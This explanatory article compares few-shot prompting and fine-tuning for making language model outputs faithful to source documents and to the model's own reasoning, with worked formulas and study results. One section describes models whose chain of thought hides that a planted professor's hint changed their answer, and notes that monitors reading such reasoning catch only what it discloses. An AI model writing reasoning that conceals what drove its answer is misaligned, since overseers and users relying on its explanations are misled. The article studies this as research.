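# Fine-tuning or few-shot prompting for faithful language model outputs: what the comparisons show and what each costs

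## What is a faithful output, and how does each method try to produce one?

Few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning are two ways of adapting a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In few-shot prompting, a developer puts a few worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example outputs, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Developers use both methods to make outputs faithful, among other purposes. In this field, "faithful" can mean either true to a source that the user supplied or true to the way the model reached its answer.

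### Faithful to the source

An output is faithful to its source if it contains only what the supplied document or context supports. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the supplied text supports it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a prompt that states "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. "London" is the faithful answer because it comes from the prompt, while "Paris" is the factual one and comes from knowledge the model stored in its weights during training. With most documents the faithful and factual answers are the same, so readers can't tell from the answer which source the model used. Researchers have therefore built tests from prompts that contradict what the model learned in training.

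How faithful an output should be to its source depends on the request. Minder and colleagues describe a user who gives a model an opinion article and asks for its main argument, then asks what critics would say against it. The model should answer the first question from the article alone, but it should draw on its prior knowledge for the second, because the article is a poor guide to what critics would say.

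A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support, even if it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the year appears nowhere in the article. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a politician who does not exist. The paper classes both as extrinsic hallucinations, meaning material absent from the source. An intrinsic hallucination misstates something in the source. For example, another model called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, when the article names him as Goldsmith's likely rival.

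Their annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 such articles, written by four models and by the BBC's own journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong as well as unsupported. The models were small and are long out of use, so the 70% figure has little bearing on current systems.

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues would accept one that improves the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that factual additions could improve a summary. That seems reasonable for a news digest, but much less so for a summary of a patient's record, which a doctor may read instead of the record. Such a summary might list a drug because most people with the diagnosis take it, and be right only by luck, because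 this patient does take it but nobody wrote it down. The same line could be wrong in the next patient's summary, and the doctor could not tell without checking the record. For this use, the property to control is source faithfulness, so even a true addition counts as a fabrication.

Papers define faithfulness and factuality differently. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes them in the same way, but Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani (2025), in *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, put more under faithfulness, including failures to follow instructions and contradictions within a model's reasoning. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) treats grounding in a document as one of four parts of factuality, and separately scores what a model knows unaided. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes such overlaps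 as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. Readers therefore can't compare hallucination rates from different papers without checking what each paper counted.

### Faithful to the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Reasoning faithfulness means that this text, or any other explanation the model gives, reflects what actually led to the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looks wrong.

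*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example. A multiple-choice question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly picks the Mississippian culture. The researchers then add a line to the user's message saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the Hohokam, and the model switches to B. In one response, it explains that the Hohokam built temple mounds and grew maize and squash, but never mentions the professor. That reasoning is unfaithful because the hint changed the answer and the explanation omits it. Another response gives the same wrong answer but is faithful, because the model says that "Mississippian" seems the better fit, notes the professor's choice and defers to it.

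Faithful reasoning need not be good reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) acknowledge that a model trained by their method may still defer to professors, as long as its reasoning mentions this. One kind of faithfulness also doesn't guarantee the other. If a model answers "London" because the prompt asserted it, but then explains that it remembered the fact from an atlas, the answer is faithful to the source but the explanation is not faithful to the model's reasoning.

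Hase and Potts note that people read chains of thought to learn why a model behaved as it did, and that other models now read them to look for safety problems. These reviewers can only catch what the text discloses. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) instead consider a doctor who uses the reasoning to decide how far to trust a model's recommendation.

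Nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning directly enough to settle whether an explanation is faithful to it, so every measure is indirect, and the choice of measure can change the result substantially. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve openly available models with a professor's hint. In the cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 53.9% of the time according to one automated judge, and 97.3% of the time according to a procedure that searched for telltale phrases first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against a yes-or-no verdict. Because an explanation simplifies what the model computed and must lose something, they prefer to ask how faithful it is, and on which tasks and inputs.

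### Few-shot prompting

Brown, Mann and colleagues established the terms that most later work uses in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, without changing its weights. Zero-shot prompts contained an instruction and no examples. One-shot prompts added one worked example, or demonstration, and few-shot prompts included as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Researchers also call this use of demonstrations in-context learning.

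Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, write few-shot prompting as a conditional probability. In slightly adapted notation:

$$p_\theta(y \mid C, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t}), \qquad C = \left(x^{(1)}, y^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(k)}, y^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the new input, such as a passage with a question about it, and $y$ is the output, which has $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the output tokens before it. $C$ is the string of $k$ demonstrations, and $x^{(i)}$ and $y^{(i)}$ are the input and output of the $i$-th demonstration. $p_\theta(a \mid b)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to text $a$ when it follows text $b$. The $\prod$ multiplies the probabilities of the individual tokens to get the probability of the whole output. When $k = 0$, there are no demonstrations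 and the prompt is zero-shot.

To encourage source faithfulness, a developer can fill $C$ with passages that make surprising claims, each followed by a question and an answer based on the passage. The developer hopes the model will continue the pattern, making "London" more probable when the French question comes last. For reasoning faithfulness, each demonstration also needs a chain of thought between the question and the answer. Ley and colleagues used chains of thought that had scored well on a test of faithfulness.

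Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one it saw in training. In either case, the choice of demonstrations matters considerably. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 five different random sets of demonstrations for judging whether film reviews were positive, its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. The choice can also affect fabrication. In one of their examples, GPT-3 had to describe a table of sports statistics. After randomly chosen demonstrations, it mentioned a "senior year" and the "University of Texas", neither of which was in the table. Its description was more accurate when the demonstrations were selected for their similarity to the table. This is a single example from an old model, but it shows why few-shot prompting should not be treated as one fixed method.

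### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the same kind of material, inputs paired with good outputs, and uses it to adjust $\theta$. The training procedure minimises a quantity called the loss. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives it as the negative log-probability of the example outputs, and *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) spells it out token by token. Summed over the whole training set, the two forms are equal:

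$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\left(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\right) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}_{<t}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the loss for a model with weights $\theta$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. Example $i$ has input $x^{(i)}$ and output $y^{(i)}$, which is $T_i$ tokens long. The output's token at position $t$ is $y^{(i)}_t$, and the tokens before it are $y^{(i)}_{<t}$. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign makes the loss small when those probabilities are high.

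The London prompt could be a training example with "London" as its one-token output. The example adds 2.30 to the loss (using natural logarithms) if the model gives "London" a probability of 0.1, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Training computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, shifts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this over many examples.

The formula for supervised fine-tuning has no term for faithfulness. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* describes the target at each position as a probability of 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. Training therefore penalises an equally faithful paraphrase and rewards matching the example even when it is unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues identified this as a source of trouble in summarisation, because the BBC summaries in their training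 data often contained true details that the articles lacked, and a model trained to reproduce such summaries learns to add details missing from its source. A bad demonstration in a prompt could presumably do similar harm, but a developer can check ten demonstrations far more easily than a training set of some 204,000 articles.

Few-shot prompting keeps $\theta$ fixed and adds $C$ to the model's input, while fine-tuning drops $C$ and looks for a new $\theta$ under which $x$ alone is enough. Both methods can use the same examples, and Minder and colleagues and Ley and colleagues each drew the examples for both methods from a single pool. However, the model that receives a few-shot prompt has usually been fine-tuned already. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* describes supervised fine-tuning as a common first stage in turning a raw model into an assistant, so the comparisons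 usually test further fine-tuning on a narrower task.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory and produces a full-sized new model for each task. To reduce both memory and storage, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction, so the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times m$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 4. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size found in GPT-3, that means 98,304 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.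 Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reduced memory further by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 and converting them back to 16 bits whenever the model computes with them. This let them fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48-gigabyte processor, where regular fine-tuning needed more than 780 gigabytes. In their tests, QLoRA matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning, provided that every layer had its own added matrices.

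### What each method leaves behind

Few-shot prompting adds demonstrations to the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. Anyone with access to the prompt can read the demonstrations, replace one that turns out to be misleading, and see the effect on the next request. However, the demonstrations must be included in every request, and they take up room that the source document might need.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it affects every later prompt, including those unrelated to the training examples. A developer who finds a flaw in the examples has to correct them and train again. LoRA makes the change easier to undo, since subtracting $BA$ restores the original matrix. Adding the product of another pair then switches the model to another task. Undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights.

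## What would a fair comparison of the two methods look like?

A fair comparison of few-shot prompting and fine-tuning uses the same model for both and draws their examples from the same pool. It also reports the model's zero-shot score, to show whether either method helped. The test should include both inputs that resemble the examples and inputs that don't (out-of-distribution inputs), since a model can learn a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs. The score also has to measure faithfulness itself. Published comparisons often miss at least one of these conditions, and that can change which method appears to be better.

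### Matching the models

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) points out that most early comparisons used a large model for prompting, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, and a much smaller one for fine-tuning, such as RoBERTa-large with 350 million. The prompted model did better on out-of-distribution tests, so some researchers concluded that few-shot prompting generalises better, but the 500-fold difference in size could explain the result just as well.

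Mosbach and colleagues instead applied both methods to the same seven OPT models from Meta, which range from 125 million to 30 billion weights. In the main experiments, they used 16 labelled examples for each method and repeated each test with ten random draws of examples. Two of their datasets, RTE and MNLI, test whether one sentence follows from another. For the out-of-distribution test, they used part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that label one sentence as following from another whenever the two share their words. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". A third dataset, on recognising duplicate questions, was less useful because most models did no better than always giving the more common answer.

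Fine-tuning produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose one. The table gives fine-tuning's average lead over few-shot prompting on HANS, in percentage points of accuracy, for the three largest models. A negative number means few-shot prompting did better.

| Examples from | Checkpoint chosen by its score on | 6.7 billion weights | 13 billion | 30 billion |
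|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | familiar inputs | +12 | +11 | −2 |
| MNLI | familiar inputs | +9 | +8 | 0 |
| RTE | HANS | +15 | +14 | +6 |
| MNLI | HANS | +12 | +11 | +10 |

Few-shot prompting's supposed advantage disappeared when the models were the same size. But at 30 billion weights, fine-tuning led only when the researchers used HANS to choose the checkpoint. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but found that 50 labelled HANS examples were enough to pick a good checkpoint of the 13-billion-weight model. That is still three times the number of examples each method had to learn from, and few-shot prompting was given no extra examples. When the checkpoint was chosen without HANS, the largest model did about 6 points better on familiar MNLI inputs with few-shot prompting than with fine-tuning.

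The results also varied widely with the set of demonstrations drawn. With MNLI demonstrations, the largest model averaged 56.7% on HANS, where guessing gets 50%, but its best run reached 72.3%. A researcher who tried only one set could have reached very different conclusions depending on which set it was. These models are now old, and their prompts could not hold even 32 RTE examples, a limit that current models don't have. The tests also measured classification, not faithfulness. A fair comparison still needs matched models, though some later clinical comparisons again use different models for the two methods.

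### Controlling what there is to learn

When tests use ordinary language, the model may also have seen the test data during its original training, and it is hard to say how much one set of texts differs from another. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by using formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by explicit rules. In one of their languages, a rule produces either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and higher-level rules arrange such blocks into longer strings. They tested 18 openly available models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Each model got sample strings, either as training data or in its prompt, and no instructions. They used up to 1,024 samples, or as many as the prompt could hold.

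Ghosh and colleagues found that judging the methods by their loss on new valid strings, where lower is better, could mislead. As they supplied more examples, the loss fell on valid strings but also on similar invalid ones. They therefore checked whether a model could tell the two apart. They made invalid strings by adding, deleting or replacing a single token, then calculated how often a valid string had a lower loss than an invalid one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

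Fine-tuning did better than few-shot prompting in most models on new strings from the same language as the examples. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Few-shot prompting scores varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples, they averaged 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families but 0.59 for Llama-3. Three models of about 7 billion weights came close to their fine-tuned versions. Prompting scores also fell more when the researchers replaced the digits with tokens that models rarely see in training, even though the rules stayed the same.

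For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers changed between one and five rules, so a string might contain "1 3 2" where the original language had "1 2 3". The two methods scored about the same, but both did well only when a single rule had changed and failed on the more distant languages.

This comparison is cleaner than the OPT study but further from practical use. The models had no instruction training, and learning which digits may follow which is very different from learning to stick to a document. The tie also did not carry over to ordinary sentences. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar genres. They argue that genre is a poor way to separate familiar tests from unfamiliar ones, and they suspect that one Qwen model had already been trained on the data.

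Few-shot prompting can do better than fine-tuning on a different kind of unfamiliar input. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. For example, they tested whether the model, given "femp are more dangerous than glon", would conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. The model was better at such reversals, and at combining two facts to reach a third, when the facts were in its prompt.

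The gap was largest for a set of fictional celebrities. The fine-tuned model had seen certain names followed by descriptions, and it had to pick the right name when given only the description. The prompted model was almost perfect, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. That is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, because the fine-tuned model always preferred wrong names that had appeared as answers in its training. Lampinen and colleagues then had a model write out inferences from the facts in its prompt and added these to the training data. After that, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting or better on most of the tests.

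The prompts in this study contained all or much of the training set rather than a few demonstrations, so the study compares two ways of giving a model information. In a test of source faithfulness, both methods have the document in the prompt, so they benefit equally from having the facts there and differ only in the examples of how to use them. The study's result still shows that "out-of-distribution" can mean quite different things, and that a tie on one such test does not predict the result on another.

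### When a higher score means more fabrication

All these studies measured something other than faithfulness, and in summarisation the usual measure can favour the less faithful output. The clearest case is XSum, the set of BBC articles and one-sentence summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied. *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) reports XSum scores for both methods. PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion weights, scored 10.5 on the ROUGE-2 measure with one demonstration in its prompt. A version fine-tuned on XSum's 204,000 training articles scored 18.5, and T5-base, a fine-tuned model with only 250 million weights, scored 17.0. The paper's text gives fine-tuning's lead as 15 points for T5-base and 18 for PaLM, but the scores in its table put the leads at about 6.5 and 8.

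ROUGE-2 measures how closely an output matches a reference summary, in this case the sentence that a BBC journalist wrote. It counts the pairs of neighbouring words that the two have in common:

$$\text{ROUGE-2} = 100 \times \frac{2m}{a + b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of word pairs in the output, $b$ is the number in the reference, and $m$ is the number they share. The calculation does not use the article. For example, the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination never mentions 2016, but suppose the reference is "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election". The output "The Conservatives have chosen Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor" is faithful to the article but scores only 12, because the only pair it shares with the reference is "Zac Goldsmith". The output "Zac Goldwin will contest the 2016 London mayoral election" scores 75, despite the invented name and the unsupported year.

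XSum's references make this worse. Annotators in a study by Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of them, so a summary that closely matches its reference will often contain unsupported details too. In that study, ROUGE-2 had a correlation of only 0.162 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.431 for a classifier that estimated whether the article supported the summary. When the researchers used this classifier to choose among four models' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single model. ROUGE-2 fell from 17.0 to 14.0, partly because the other three models had lower scores.

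In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate the faithfulness of summaries from both methods. On XSum, the raters judged 57% and 58% of the summaries from two fine-tuned models to be faithful, compared with 63% to 85% for models prompted with five demonstrations and 37% for the reference summaries. Across all the systems, faithfulness tended to be slightly lower where ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the references, was higher. A fine-tuned model can therefore score higher than a prompted one on overlap even though its summaries are less faithful.

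The fine-tuned and prompted models were different models, so the ratings do not show that fine-tuning was the cause. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where 84% of the references were faithful, versions of the two fine-tuned systems scored 94% and 97%, about as well as most of the prompted models. The quality of the references seems to matter more than the choice of method.

Unfaithful demonstrations similarly reduced faithfulness. Given only an instruction, Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote faithful XSum summaries 97% of the time. With five XSum demonstrations, this fell to 77%. The fine-tuned models scored 58%, so comparing them only with the five-demonstration result would make few-shot prompting look like the best method, even though the instruction alone worked better. Demonstrations can also help. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, five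 of them raised the score of the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training, from 76% to 99%.

Adding unsupported details can also become more harmful as the world changes. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested PEGASUS, one of the fine-tuned models in the human ratings above, on news from 2020 to 2022. One BBC article from 2020 quoted "the prime minister" on the coronavirus lockdown and named Boris Johnson further down. The model, fine-tuned on XSum articles from 2010 to 2017, wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron". It fabricated something in 61% of its summaries of the later BBC stories. A version fine-tuned on the CNN and Daily Mail data did so in 10% of its summaries of later CNN stories.

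Cheang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the unsupported details in XSum's references, though the two versions also summarised different stories. Both rates may be higher than for ordinary news, because the researchers chose stories involving politicians and offices that had changed hands. They also tried two automatic measures designed to detect unfaithful summaries. On the later stories, neither reached a correlation of 0.4 with human judgement, so such measures still need checking against people's ratings.

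### A checklist for reading comparisons

- Did both methods use the same model, with the same size and earlier training?
- Did the examples come from the same pool, and how many did each method get? With one demonstration against 204,000 training articles, the amount of data may explain the result.
- What did the same model score zero-shot?
- Did the researchers test on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and how did the unfamiliar ones differ?
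- Does the score measure faithfulness? If a program assigned it, how well does it agree with human judges?
- Are the example outputs themselves faithful?
- Did the researchers try several draws of examples, and did each method have the same chance to pick its best version?

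## Can ten examples in a prompt match thousands in training when a model must follow its context?

In a test of source faithfulness that Minder and colleagues published in November 2024, ten demonstrations did almost as well as fine-tuning on 2,048 examples. The study meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Its main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights and had already been trained by Meta to follow instructions. The two methods performed similarly on new questions of the same kind as the examples, but not on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning. With some of the other models tested, the two methods were not close at all.

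### A test with two right answers

Every prompt contains an instruction, a question and a passage that makes a false claim. One passage describes Bamako as the capital of Lima and praises its cathedral, markets and Peruvian food. The model has to complete the phrase "Bamako, the capital of". The correct answer is "Lima" if the instruction is to consider only the passage, and "Mali" if the instruction is to ignore it. The passage never mentions Mali, so the model has to know that answer from training.

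The passages come from Fakepedia, a collection in which a language model wrote a convincing paragraph around each false claim. The claims cover 23 kinds of fact, such as capitals and the makers of products.

Minder and colleagues count an example as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. They call the resulting score pair accuracy. In slightly adapted notation:

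$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(q,c) \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(q,c,\text{follow}) = a_c\right] \times \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(q,c,\text{ignore}) = a_0\right]$$

$S$ is the set of test examples and $|S|$ is its size. Each example has a question $q$ and a passage $c$. $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer when it always picks its most probable next token. The passage supports the answer $a_c$, while $a_0$ is the answer that holds without the passage. Each $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

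For the Bamako example, a model that answers "Lima" under the first instruction and "Mali" under the second scores 1 × 1 = 1. A model that answers "Lima" both times scores 1 × 0 = 0. A model that always copied from the passage would therefore get half of the individual prompts right but have a pair accuracy of 0%. One that chose at random between the two answers each time would average 25%.

Source faithfulness concerns only the first instruction, to follow the passage. High pair accuracy guarantees high faithfulness, since a model that scores 92% must have followed the passage correctly at least 92% of the time when told to. Low pair accuracy is harder to interpret because the model may have failed at either task. It could follow passages perfectly but be unable to ignore them.

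The researchers used QLoRA to fine-tune the model's attention components, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For few-shot prompting, they put ten examples before the test question. Their sample prompt shows the same passage twice in a row, once with each instruction, so the change in the answer can only come from the instruction.

### Where the tie holds

The paper's text reports pair accuracy on new Fakepedia questions of about 90% for fine-tuning and about 88% for ten demonstrations, while its later charts show 95% and 92%. The gap is two or three points, and both methods did far better than the instruction alone, which reached 45%.

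The researchers repeated the test with a second wording of the instruction, in which "Context weight: 1" meant that the model should follow the passage and "Context weight: 0" meant that it should ignore it. They also tested instruction-trained models from Mistral and Google, and the base version of Llama, which had no instruction training. The table gives pair accuracy in percent, taken from the charts.

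| Model | Wording of the instruction | 10 demonstrations | Fine-tuned on 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | plain English | 92 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | number | 56 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | plain English | 25 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | number | 31 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3-Instruct | plain English | 36 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | plain English | 85 | 84 |

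Ten demonstrations kept up with fine-tuning only in the instruction-trained Llama and Gemma models, and for Llama only with the plain-English instruction. With Mistral, demonstrations scored 56 points below fine-tuning. The base version of Llama, given demonstrations and the plain-English instruction, scored no better than random guessing between the two answers. Fine-tuning scored at least 83% in every row. A developer who tested only Gemma or only Mistral could therefore be misled about whether demonstrations are enough for other models.

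Fine-tuning on one wording also helped with the other, but more in one direction. Llama models trained on the numbers did well when the instruction came in plain English, while models trained on plain English did less well with the numbers. Minder and colleagues find this unsurprising, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to follow written instructions, but its training had probably never included a "context weight". Mistral did much worse than Llama when moving from plain English to numbers, and Gemma did better than Mistral.

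### Harder questions

The researchers then changed the questions but kept the same Fakepedia demonstrations and fine-tuned models. In one test, the passage implied the false answer without stating it. For example, it might say that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the question would ask which country Tunis is in. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell only from 95% to 92%, while the score with ten demonstrations dropped sharply.

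The other test used arithmetic. A prompt might say that 5 = 9 and ask for (5 + 1)/2. A model that ignores the context should answer 3, while one that follows it should compute (9 + 1)/2 and answer 5. Both methods scored far lower on this test than on Fakepedia. The fine-tuned model got 53%, compared with 31% for the same model without examples or fine-tuning.

In arithmetic, a model can choose the right source and still calculate the wrong answer. Minder and colleagues note that their models generally did better when the context stated the final answer, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changed one part of the sum and left the model to work out the rest. Neither fine-tuning on passages that state the answer nor ten demonstrations of the same kind give a model much practice at calculating.

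Even on the implied answers, where fine-tuning was strong, its results depended on the model. Fine-tuned Gemma maintained its performance about as well as Llama, but fine-tuned Mistral's dropped considerably.

### One direction in one layer

Minder and colleagues found evidence that Llama already has an internal setting for whether to answer from the context or from its prior knowledge. Neither few-shot prompting nor fine-tuning would then have to create one, which may explain why ten examples can match 2,048.

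They began with the fine-tuned model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each of which adds to a list of 4,096 numbers kept for each token. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction. They then copied some layers' attention output at the last token of the prompt from the first run into the second and checked whether the answer changed. Copying the attention output of layers 12 to 16 reliably switched the answer from the passage's to the true one, or the reverse. The passage's answer became probable only after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seemed to determine which source the model used, and later layers seemed to retrieve the answer.

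Next, they looked for a single direction that carries this choice. Let $h$ be the list of numbers after layer 16, treated as a vector, and let $u$ be a direction of length 1. The number $u^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $u$. The researchers replaced that one number with another value, $k$, and left everything else in $h$ alone:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + k\,u$$

To find $u$, they swapped in $k$ from the run with the opposite instruction. They froze the model's weights and adjusted $u$ until the swap made the model give the other prompt's answer.

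They then removed the instruction from the prompts and set the value by hand, using $k = 6$ to make the model follow the passage and $k = -6$ to make it ignore the passage. If a prompt had left the value at −2, for instance, they would add $8u$ to bring it to 6.

Setting the value by hand gave a pair accuracy of 83% in the fine-tuned model, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction also worked in the Llama model that had never trained on the task. With no demonstrations, setting the value by hand gave 73%, while written instructions gave 45%. That model could already produce both answers to most questions, but it often failed to choose the one the instruction called for.

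The base model scored 0% when the researchers set the value without giving any demonstrations, which they attributed to its lack of instruction training. When they set the value and also put ten demonstrations in the prompt, it scored much higher than the 25% it had reached with demonstrations and written instructions alone. So the base model also had the internal setting, but ten demonstrations had not taught it to connect the setting to the instruction, whereas fine-tuning apparently did.

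The researchers also measured the gap between the average $u^\top h$ under each of the two instructions, for each version of the model, with and without examples or training. Versions with a larger gap tended to have higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. In Mistral and Gemma, where the researchers found a direction in the same way, the correlation was above 0.87. The correlation alone could mean only that better models differ from worse ones in many ways. The experiments that set $u^\top h$ by hand are stronger evidence because doing so changed the answers.

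Setting this one direction by hand gave 73%, well short of the 92% that ten demonstrations achieved, so the demonstrations must have done something more. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) found something similar on other tasks. Noise in a small set of directions quickly ruined the model's inferences, while the model tolerated considerable noise in the rest. Yet the remaining directions alone still gave 39% accuracy at first, rising to 58% as the number of demonstrations grew.

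### Do demonstrations teach or remind?

Earlier evidence had suggested that demonstrations often draw out an ability the model already has and teach it little. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options. For example, a prompt for detecting hate speech might label a friendly tweet as hateful. If the models were learning the task from the examples, their performance should have fallen sharply.

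The study covered 26 datasets and six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, though the two largest models were tested on only six of the datasets. Random answers in the demonstrations lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Using more than eight demonstrations also brought little improvement, whether their answers were right or wrong.

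Other changes to the demonstrations hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answer options with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the answer directly. The demonstrations seemed to work mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was a clear exception. It lost nearly 10 points in classification when every answer was wrong, so it had been using the answers to some extent.

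This account fits much of what Minder and colleagues found. If demonstrations mostly get a model to use an ability it already has, ten should be enough when the model already nearly understands the instruction. They should be too few when it doesn't, as happened with the base version of Llama and with the numerical wording. Fine-tuning provides enough examples for the model to learn the missing connection. The account also fits fine-tuning's lead in the formal-language tests by Ghosh and colleagues, because the rules were invented and the models had no existing ability to use.

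But demonstrations must do more than remind the model. With the numerical wording, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 6% without examples and 56% with ten. It had probably learned from the examples what "0" and "1" meant, which it could only do by using the pairing of answers with numbers. A hateful tweet is also recognisably hateful whatever its label, whereas the instruction alone determines whether the model should answer that Bamako is the capital of "Lima" or of "Mali". Random answers in the examples might therefore do much more harm in this task, but Minder and colleagues did not test them.

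The effect of the ten demonstrations faded on questions whose answers the passage only implied, while that of fine-tuning mostly lasted. This is harder for the idea to explain, because the model chooses between the passage and stored knowledge in both cases, so a reminder should carry over from stated answers to implied ones. The internal direction did carry over, and when the researchers set it by hand in the model that had never trained on the task, it matched or beat written instructions on the new kinds of question. The demonstrations may have faded because they work partly by resembling the question that follows, which would agree with the losses Min and colleagues saw from unrelated example text. Another possible reason is that ten passages that state their answers encourage the model to copy. But the fine-tuning passages also stated their answers, so copying alone would not explain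 why fine-tuning held up better.

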